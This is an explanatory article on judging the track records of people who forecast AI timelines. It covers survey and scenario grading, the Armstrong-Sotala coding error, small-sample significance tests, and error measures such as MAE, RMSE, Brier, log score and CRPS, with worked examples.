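# Evaluating the Track Records of AI Timeline Forecasters: Error Measures and Significance Tests for Small Samples

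## What there is to score in an AI forecaster's record

An AI forecast is a claim about when artificial intelligence will reach some capability, or about how capable it will be by a given date. People made such claims before the field had its name. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) begins with Alan Turing, who in 1950 expected a 30% pass rate on his test of machine conversation by 2000. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 count by the research project AI Impacts, which found around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI.

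Policymakers and companies plan with AI timeline forecasts, so it matters whose forecasts have been good. The obvious evidence is a forecaster's *track record*, meaning the forecasts that have already resolved, each with the date the forecaster made it. *Resolution* is the official answer to a question under rules written beforehand. A researcher may be well known for twenty years of statements about AI and still have no track record, because none of the statements included a date or none of the dates has come.

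### Dates, levels and probabilities

A *timeline forecast* gives a date. The best-known series comes from the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts began in 2016. Respondents estimate the date by which there is a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. HLMI is similar to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no single definition. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the 50% date as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round.

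A *capability forecast* gives the level of performance that AI will reach by a fixed date. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the coming years. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

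A forecaster can also fix the event and the deadline and state only a probability. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% probability that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar reward) during 2025. jessicata graded the forecast false in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection on the forum LessWrong. That single miss is weak evidence about McLau's skill as a forecaster, since even perfectly judged 60% forecasts fail about four times in ten.

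The formats overlap, because someone who gives a probability for every year has also given a date, the year in which the probability passes 50%. Statisticians call the whole curve a cumulative distribution function. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, collected points on this curve from 352 machine-learning researchers. One version of the questionnaire fixed the probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and asked for years, and the other fixed the years and asked for probabilities. The answers differed, although the two versions are logically equivalent. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019, those given fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than those given fixed years. Two forecasters can therefore appear to disagree partly because they were asked in different formats.

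Reducing the curve to its value at one deadline also loses information. Zhang and colleagues imagine a question about whether an event will happen by 7 July, when it actually happens on 14 July. A forecaster who gave it a high probability would score badly for being a week off.

### What makes a forecast scorable

Scoring a forecast requires its exact wording, the date it was made, a deadline, and a rule for deciding the outcome.

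In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". jessicata graded this false "in the relevant sense" and dismissed the number of lines as a measure. A reader objected that lines are a natural way to count code. The discussion then turned to code merged at large technology companies, economically useful code, and code at Anthropic alone. Amodei's forecast had a number and a deadline, but two fair-minded graders could still mark it differently. Wording also matters in formal surveys. In the latest AI Impacts round, the 50% date for HLMI was 2042, while the date for full automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers do not fully understand the gap.

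Scorers can also easily get the date of a forecast wrong. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026, but the respondents had answered in December 2024, so a scorer who used the publication date would penalise them for not knowing nearly two years of news. Even a few weeks can matter. On April 20, 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels, opened a survey that asked what the "80% time horizon" would be at the end of the year. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that the best AI completes with 80% success, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. It was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on May 8, while the survey was still open. People who answered after that day could therefore use a result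 that was unavailable to earlier respondents.

Forecasts often only imply a deadline. "Within thirty years" may name a range or an end date, and Armstrong had to read the surrounding text to decide which. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". The two probably do not disagree by half a century, but a scorer who takes the midpoint of every range will put them 50 years apart.

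The resolution rule determines what a forecaster's score measures. If a forecast resolves by a poll of colleagues, a forecaster could predict the poll correctly and still be wrong about AI. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the text after criticism.

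### Where the records come from

Expert surveys provide numbers, known dates and a common questionnaire, but rarely a record for any one person. Grace and colleagues ran their survey confidentially and showed each of their 32 shorter-range "milestones" to a random subset of respondents, sometimes as few as 24. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 participants in that survey three years later and could match only 49 of them to their earlier answers. Most survey records therefore describe a group whose members change from round to round.

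Tournaments and standing panels come closest to what a statistician would want, because everyone answers the same questions, with deadlines and written rules. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys of what computer scientists, economists and technologists expect. The institute behind it also surveys the public and superforecasters, who were selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. LEAP's weakness is that it is new. Open forecasting sites add many more questions. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects medians from two of them, Metaculus and Manifold, some as dates and others as the chance of an event by a date. Participants on these sites choose which questions to answer and when, so two people's records may hardly overlap.

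Public statements go back furthest but are the messiest material. Many contain no probability, and there is no common set of questions, since one person talks about robots and another about theorems. They are also a skewed sample. jessicata found that most of the evaluated predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress, but added that people who expect impressive AI soon are more likely to make notable predictions about it. AI Impacts compared statements with surveys of similar people and found that the dates in the statements were on the order of a decade earlier. It calls the comparison rough, and the difference was small or absent in about half of the surveys.

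Some scenarios are graded by the people who wrote them. *AI 2027* scored roughly 65% on its quantitative predictions, measured as a "pace of progress" where 100% means exactly as fast as the scenario. That figure averages over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which would otherwise dominate. Their argument is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results.

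An earlier scenario by the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was judged more loosely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like" had got nearly everything right, then listed misses. American chip export controls came in late 2022, when he had predicted mid-2024, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years before his date. A reader cannot calculate an error rate from this verdict without a count of all the claims. Scenarios also don't give a probability for each claim. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers chose detail even though a vaguer story would be more likely to be true. Scoring every sentence of a scenario as a confident forecast would penalize its writers for being specific.

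### The 95 predictions of 2012

Armstrong and Sotala made an early attempt to judge many AI forecasters together. Researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) had searched literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one date for human-level AI. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given for a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert where a source reported several. If a predictor gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date.

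The analysis then compared how far in the future the predictions had placed AI. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The graph of the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the graphs for those two groups. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failures, and that nothing indicated that experts added value.

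The finding about experts rests on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) reported that the public dataset has no column separating experts from non-experts. The analysts had apparently misread a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" is one of eight possible entries and appears 62 times. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others fall into both supposed groups because they gave reasons on one occasion and not on another. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error. Armstrong's recount, in the blog version of the correction, AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, sorts people by occupation. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists.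 The groups' predictions differ, although he calls the data "incredibly sparse".

Even with correct labels, the comparison could not have shown who was more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived. The paper compared forecasts with other forecasts, and the only outcomes it included were 15 predicted dates that had already passed. Those dates necessarily came from people who had predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon or had made their forecasts long ago.

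AI Impacts later cleaned the database by removing duplicates, survey summaries and predictions that one person repeated within ten years. This removed a third of the entries and left 65, but the median date on Armstrong's reading stayed at 2030. The median moved to 2037 when AI Impacts instead recorded the year from which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not.

### Error, luck and the words for them

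*Error* is the gap between a forecast and the outcome. The SWE-bench forecast in *AI 2027* had an error of 10.5 percentage points. The *loss difference* between two forecasters, A and B, on a question they share is A's error score minus B's. LEAP's median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. If the answer were 5 hours, the experts would be off by 1.6 hours and the public by 2. With the experts as A, the loss difference would be −0.4 hours, which favours the experts.

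The average loss difference over many questions will favor one forecaster, if only by luck. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that A and B are equally accurate, so the long-run average would be zero. The *standard error* measures how far an average over this many questions typically falls from its long-run value. A lead of one standard error is weak evidence of a difference in accuracy, while a lead of four is hard to explain by chance.

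The *p-value* turns this comparison into a probability, the chance that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. The MIRI data can be used to test a different null hypothesis, that early predictors were no more optimistic than later ones. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, 30 years being the dataset's median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so with probability (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. This is the probability of the data given the null hypothesis, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

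*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 researchers with their own answers from 2016 and found that the group's 50% date for HLMI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. This large shift was not statistically significant, which they attribute to the small size of the group. A test with low power will often miss a real difference, so "no significant difference" between two forecasters may mean only that they answered too few of the same questions.

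### A new supply of answers

For most of the field's history, forecasters had hardly any questions in common. Armstrong and Sotala wrote in 2012 that empirical evidence was "generally non-existent" in AI prediction. Grace and colleagues expected the milestones in their survey to eventually provide evidence about the reliability of individual experts, since respondents expected 20 of the 32 within ten years, a period that ended in 2026.

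Benchmarks have shortened the wait for forecasts to resolve. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and since AI companies publish scores when they release models, a question about the best score by December has an answer by about January. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that all five benchmark questions in the AI Digest's 2025 survey resolved within about a year, and the first predictions in *AI 2027* could be graded less than a year after they were made. Resolved forecasts are still scarce, however. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, lists this scarcity among the field's main weaknesses. It also notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Once the top scores are close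 to the maximum, further questions about that benchmark no longer distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, and forecasters have to start again on a new benchmark.

Most AGI forecasts cannot be scored yet because the years they name still lie ahead. When one of those years arrives, people may not agree on whether AGI exists. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews gave 103 AI researchers the same definition of AGI in an October 2026 poll, and 22.3% said it already exists while 24.3% expected it within two years.

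## Three views of what track records can show

Nearly all the AI forecasts that had resolved by late 2026 were about benchmarks, company revenue and other things only a year or two away. People disagree about how much these forecasts help in choosing between AGI dates. Some would use them to decide whom to believe. Some think there are too few to tell one forecaster from another. Others doubt that skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores has much to do with skill at predicting AGI. A person can hold both of the last two views.

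### Track records should decide whom to believe

Without a record, a reader has to judge forecasters by their credentials, their confidence or the appeal of their arguments. Credentials were a poor guide in at least one case. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take years. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Both men were prominent and confident, so a reader in 2025 could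 not have used either quality to choose between them.

Scorekeepers, as one might call the people who hold this view, want to judge forecasters by a list of their written forecasts, with dates and numbers. Their best evidence comes from the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Tetlock followed political experts for about two decades and found that the famous ones predicted no better than the obscure ones. He and Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency in the early 2010s. Volunteers put probabilities on questions with fixed deadlines. Those who did best in one year, called superforecasters, tended to stay ahead in the next, which luck alone would not explain.

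Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, still argues in this spirit. Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, wants to set aside the "armchair pundits" and hold "a proper competition". He is writing about AI systems that make forecasts, but his standard also applies to people who make forecasts about AI. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains part of what that standard requires. ForecastBench is a leaderboard that compares AI systems with superforecasters, and the company objects that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024 while the AI systems are now answering different ones. In a fair contest, both would answer the same questions at the same time. The objection is sound, although the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result.

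Scoring may also help forecasters improve. The AI Futures Project says it deliberately filled *AI 2027* with "concrete, falsifiable predictions", and it now treats its grades as "an additional method of forecasting AI timelines". If events have so far moved at some fraction of the scenario's pace, the project can stretch the rest of the scenario to match. Todd reviewed his own forecasts and found two mistakes behind the ones that were too slow. He had put his numbers halfway between the older trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024, and he had misjudged how benchmark scores rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. He could not have found either mistake if he had not written down numbers. He reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both, though this is his own assessment over a short period.

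Todd also uses the record to judge which forecasters to trust. In his comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader who heard a company leader promise something in six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". This result is awkward for the tournament tradition because superforecasters, who have the best general records, came out near the bottom. Someone who judges forecasters by their records can consistently accept the result and follow whoever has the best record on AI.

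### The records are too thin to rank individuals

Nikos Bosse, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, writes in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* that "even if both forecasters are equally good, one of them has to win." Winning is some evidence of skill, he adds, "but not that much". He worries about what people conclude from the scores. He simulated contests in which one forecaster always knew the true probabilities and every question was independent of the others. With 100 questions, a standard test still failed to detect a fairly large gap in skill more often than it detected one.

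Records in AI are much shorter than that. Todd judges five of the forecasts he made as a LEAP member, some before their deadlines had passed. AI Digest's survey for 2025 had five benchmark questions. Suppose A is closer than B on all five. If the two were equally accurate and the questions were independent, there would be a one in 16 chance (6.25%) that either forecaster would be closer on all five by luck. So if we count only who was closer, even a perfect score on five questions misses the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

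The questions are not independent either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, but that some experts see no special problem. Because AI capabilities rise together, these experts suggest treating the misses of 2022 to 2026 as "one big correlated failure" and expecting forecasters to do better later. Todd's account of his errors fits this reading. His early forecasts for mathematics and coding both depended on whether the faster trend would last, which nobody knew at the time. Someone who bet on the faster trend for a bad reason would have scored well on both.

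Economists faced the same problem with forecasts of growth and inflation. A record may cover only a few dozen quarters, and a forecaster who is too high in one quarter is often too high in the next. In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test of whether the average loss difference is zero. Two years later, David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold showed that the test indicates a difference too often in short records, and they published a correction. With a small sample, a test may therefore lack the power to detect a real difference, and it may also give a significant result when the difference is due to luck.

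The largest relevant tournament gives these sceptics some support. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Records of this length can separate people who forecast seriously from people who don't, even if they can't show which of the serious groups is better.

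A reader of Bosse's essay asked whether it matters which of two forecasters a decision-maker follows if 100 questions can't show which is better. Bosse replied that being consistently off by around ten percentage points does matter, and that a gap of this size is still hard to detect. Ten points could surely change a government's decision about how urgently to prepare for AGI.

### Near-term accuracy need not carry over to AGI dates

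Even if the records were long enough and A had clearly beaten B, people who hold the third view would still ask what A had been good at. They start from Sarma and colleagues' observation that AGI "is a one-time event that has not occurred", so nobody has a record of predicting it. Sarma and colleagues accept that many forecasters now have enough resolved forecasts for outsiders to evaluate. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But they argue that a forecaster might be well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether an AI system will score above 90% by 2025 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and badly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level general intelligence. They rate the growth of computing power as a highly robust signal and specific AGI dates as a weak one, partly because the dates have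 no track record.

The review also cites Armstrong and Sotala's flawed comparison of experts with non-experts, but the argument about transfer doesn't need it.

Forecasting skill might not carry over from geopolitics to AI for several reasons, one of which is method. Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before, and adjust it slightly for the case at hand. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that in AI this works less well than reasoning from a broad idea, such as the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power. The XPT results are consistent with that. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and subject experts 24.6%. Four related questions are weak evidence, but they show that an excellent record in geopolitics doesn't guarantee a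 good one in AI. No one knows which approach will do better over the next twenty years.

A forecaster can also get most of the assumptions right and the date wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive from how much computing power it would need and how quickly the industry was acquiring that power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her disputed assumptions have held up, while her central date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". AGI hasn't arrived, so this judgement is based on newer forecasts rather than an outcome. If those forecasts are anywhere near right, a forecaster could have scored very well on the inputs and still missed the date by decades.

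Finally, the forecasts that resolve soonest may cover the wrong outcomes. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete and compares them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, he says, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or the METR trend implied. His analysis uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so more data could change the result. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He grants that those who made the first prediction "have clearly been correct" and asks where the growth and the job losses are. If AGI means machines that can do most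 economically valuable work, a record on benchmark questions covers only part of what an AGI forecaster has to get right.

Scorekeepers can fairly reply that expertise, good arguments and detailed models of computing power have no track record on AGI either. If near-term accuracy can't be trusted to carry over to AGI forecasts, it isn't obvious why anything else should be.

### Where the views part

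**The error measure.** Someone who makes many small misses and one enormous one may beat a rival on mean absolute error (MAE) but lose on root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large misses more weight. The scale matters too. Todd points out that on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, although the second is five times larger in percentage points. If sensible measures put different people first, scorekeepers would have to admit that the winner depends on the choice of measure. If the order is the same under all of them, small-sample sceptics can no longer attribute a result they distrust to that choice, although they can still attribute it to luck.

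**The treatment of dates.** A forecast of AGI in 2040 can't be judged yet, but a forecast of AGI by 2020 has already failed. Someone who put 60% on AGI by 2025 should also lose points, even if AGI arrives in 2040. If scorers can set such penalties fairly, transfer sceptics can no longer claim that AGI forecasts have no record. If they can't, the scorekeepers' record omits the forecasts people care about most. Scorers must also decide which date to grade. As Todd notes, *AI 2027* described its writers' single most likely outcome, which came earlier than their median. Grading it as a median forecast would make their timelines look shorter than they were.

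Bosse used a paired t-test, which compares the average difference in score on shared questions with the difference that luck would produce. A reader suspected that a test designed for yes-or-no outcomes could detect more, but neither he nor Bosse could name one. If someone finds a better test, small-sample sceptics would have to withdraw some of their verdicts of "no difference". If the usual tests give false alarms on short records, some of the gaps that scorekeepers report will no longer be statistically significant.

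**The number of questions.** The relevant number is the effective one, which allows for how closely the questions are related. If one bet on the trend decided most of the results, years of misses are little more than a single observation, and scorekeepers should stop ranking individuals until there is a wider range of outcomes to score. If the questions are largely separate, the sceptics must grant that a panel like LEAP could soon have enough of them. The evidence is mixed. Todd finds that most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics, coding and revenue, but were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now.

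**Selection.** Todd looked mainly at surveys and panels and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By September it had marked four of its five settled predictions as misses, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the predictions of people who fear AI catastrophe "nearly without exception, wrong". These conclusions can't all be true of AI forecasting in general, but each may be fair to the forecasts its author picked. If the choice of forecasts determines the result, scorekeepers would have to include only people who answered a set of questions fixed in advance, which would exclude most public figures.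 If complete lists give the same ranking as hand-picked ones, critics would have less reason to object to how the forecasts were chosen.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls discussing and updating "essential parts" of how superforecasters work, so a score that ignores revisions would miss much of their skill. But revisions make it hard to say what a person predicted. Sarma and colleagues record that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his AGI date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to a later METR report, Kokotajlo says that the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI, will happen in 2027 "after all". The milestones differ slightly, but a scorer still has to decide which forecast to count as his. If most accuracy comes from late revisions, scorekeepers must accept that they are measuring how quickly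 people follow the news, which is of limited use for a date ten years away. If the people who were best early on are still best when late revisions are excluded, transfer sceptics would have to take near-term records more seriously. Mowshowitz is dismissive of the whole exercise, writing that "past predictive failures are not what is important".

**Transfer.** The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the XPT between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the accurate forecasters did not share one view of the long run. This can't show whether their long-run views are better than other people's, because nobody knows the outcomes yet. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will allow a comparison between accuracy over two or three years and accuracy over eight. If the same people do well at both, transfer sceptics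 should concede that near-term records carry some information about AGI dates, though many AGI forecasts extend beyond eight years. If they don't, scorekeepers could still use records to choose between benchmark forecasts but would have to stop using them to choose between AGI dates. Small-sample sceptics would then have to concede that more questions about next year's benchmarks would not help settle whose AGI date to believe.

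## Choosing an error measure

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, each predicted the best AI score on eight benchmarks, and all eight results are in. The table gives the size of each miss in percentage points, using invented numbers.

| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's error | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 30 |
| B's error | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 13 | 13 |

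Forecaster A was closer on seven of the eight benchmarks but missed the last one by 30 points. Whether A has the better record depends on how heavily the error measure weights that miss.

### Absolute and squared errors

*Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the misses. If x is the forecast, y the outcome and n the number of questions, then

MAE = (1/n) Σ |x − y|

A's errors add up to 68 points and B's to 80, so A has an MAE of 8.5 and B has an MAE of 10.0. On this measure A is the better forecaster.

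*Root mean squared error* (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares, and takes the square root to get back to percentage points:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (x − y)²]

A's squared errors add up to 1,124 and B's to 844. Dividing by eight and taking the square root gives an RMSE of 11.9 for A and 10.3 for B, so B is now ahead. A's 30-point miss on the eighth benchmark accounts for 900 of its 1,124. RMSE counts a 30-point miss as much as 36 misses of 5 points, while MAE counts it as much as six.

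The two measures can give the same ranking even with a record like A's. If A had missed the last benchmark by 24 points, A would have led on both measures, and if A had missed it by 43, B would have led on both. Between roughly 25 and 42 points, A would have led on one measure and B on the other.

Some measures, such as Huber loss, fall between squared and absolute error. Huber loss squares small errors but counts the part of an error beyond some threshold only in proportion to its size. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) shows that squared and absolute error are the limiting cases of one family of such measures. The evaluator still has to choose the threshold, which can change the ranking. A ranks ahead of B with a threshold of 10 points but behind B with a threshold of 20.

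### Means and medians

A forecaster who thinks a quantity could take several values may have to report just one, and the best choice depends on the error measure. For example, a forecaster might think that the longest software task AI can complete next year will be 2 hours with 60% probability and 12 hours with 40%. The median is 2 hours and the mean is 6. Reporting 2 gives an expected absolute error of 4 hours, since there is a 40% chance of being 10 hours off, while reporting 6 gives 4.8 hours. Under squared error, 6 is the better report, with an expected error of 24 compared with 40 for reporting 2. In general, the median minimises expected absolute error and the mean minimises expected squared error.

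An error measure that doesn't suit the type of forecast, such as a mean or a median, can make an ignorant forecaster look better than a well-informed one. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true mean for that day. A "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 compared with 0.97. Prices were usually low and occasionally very high, so the median was less than half the mean, and the statistician did worse by reporting the mean. Another forecaster with the same knowledge reported the median and had an absolute error of 0.86. On squared error, the statistician scored 5.07 and the pessimist 7.61.

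Gneiting recommends telling forecasters beforehand how they will be scored, or asking them for a particular feature of their belief, such as the median, and then using a measure that suits it. AI surveys that ask for the value or date with a 50% chance are asking for a median, so absolute error suits them. A's lead on MAE is therefore the relevant result if A and B gave medians, and B's lead on RMSE is the relevant result if they gave means, though either lead could be due to luck.

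Public AI forecasters rarely say whether they are reporting a mean, median or mode. *AI 2027* gave its writers' mode, or most likely outcome, which generally isn't the best forecast under either measure. Scorers can still calculate an MAE for such a forecast, but part of the error may come from the difference between the mode and the median.

### Scoring a probability

For yes-or-no questions, the most common measure is the *Brier score*. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

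Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

Aidan McLau's failed 60% forecast about the Millennium Prize problems scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. A forecaster who had said 10% would have scored 0.01. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, so scorers often use 0.25 as a baseline.

The Brier score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they state 70%, 0.30 if they state 100%, and 0.25 if they state 50%. The absolute gap between p and o is not a proper score. The same forecaster would expect a gap of 0.42 if they stated 70%, but only 0.30 if they stated 100%. As before, the mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error. A yes-or-no outcome with a 70% chance has a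 mean of 0.7 but a median of 1, so absolute error would reward forecasters for rounding every probability to 0 or 1.

The *log score* is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

Log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

McLau's forecast gave 40% to what happened, so its log score is ln(0.4) = −0.92. Higher scores are better, and zero is perfect. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it penalizes confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of −4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score barely changes, to 0.998, while the log score falls to −6.9. At 100%, the log score is minus infinity, and so is the forecaster's average, however good the other forecasts are. Some people think a forecaster who was certain and wrong deserves this, but a single typing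 error could also put someone at the bottom of a ranking.

In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began reporting ForecastBench results as a "Brier Index", on which coin-flip guessing scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. Good Judgment notes that the rankings stay the same, because the index only converts each forecaster's Brier score to a different scale. Like the index, RMSE takes a square root after averaging, which doesn't change the rankings either. Squaring the individual errors can change who ranks first because it happens before averaging.

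### Scoring a whole distribution

Some forecasters give a probability for every possible value of a quantity. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) measures how far this whole distribution lies from the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome being x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was x or less and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the threshold x. As Metaculus explains, the CRPS on a range from 0 to 1 is the average of the Brier scores for all thresholds.

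Suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly over benchmark scores from 60% to 80%, and the result is 75%. The forecast implied a 50% chance that the result would be at most 70%. It was higher, so the Brier score for that threshold is 0.25. The forecast also implied a 90% chance that the result would be at most 78%, which it was, so the Brier score for that threshold is 0.01. Integrating the Brier score over all thresholds gives a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 2.9 points, where lower is better. A forecaster who said "70%" would get 5, because the CRPS of a single number equals its absolute error. Evaluators can therefore use the CRPS to compare forecasters who give distributions with those who give one value.

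For a quantity, the log score is the logarithm of the probability density at the outcome, so it depends on nothing else in the forecast. If the benchmark result had been 81%, just outside the forecaster's range, the log score would have been minus infinity and the CRPS only 7.7 points. A Metaculus researcher, discussing the choice in a comment under the site's post, said that scores that depend only on the density at the outcome have more appealing theoretical properties but "in practice they likely add noise". That is a good reason to prefer the CRPS for a short record of AI forecasts, at least as the main measure.

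### Questions with different units

All eight of A and B's questions use percentages. AI surveys also ask about revenue, task length and public opinion, and the average of raw errors across such questions depends on the units. On benchmark 1, A was off by 4 points and B by 9. If A also misses a company's annual revenue by $9 billion and B misses it by $6 billion, the raw averages are 6.5 for A and 7.5 for B, so A has the lower average error. If the scorer records revenue in millions of dollars instead, the averages become 4,502 for A and 3,004.5 for B, so B has the lower average error.

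The M-competition of 1982 compared methods of extrapolating 1,001 data series. One statistician declared a method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Another, Chris Chatfield, then re-examined the data and found that five of the series had dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had made little difference. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount this in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*. (J. Scott Armstrong is not the Armstrong who analysed the 95 AI predictions.)

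**Scaling by a naive forecast.** Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, propose dividing each error by the average error that a naive forecaster would have made on the past data. The naive forecaster always predicts that the next value will equal the last one, so

Scaled error = |x − y| / (average past change from one period to the next)

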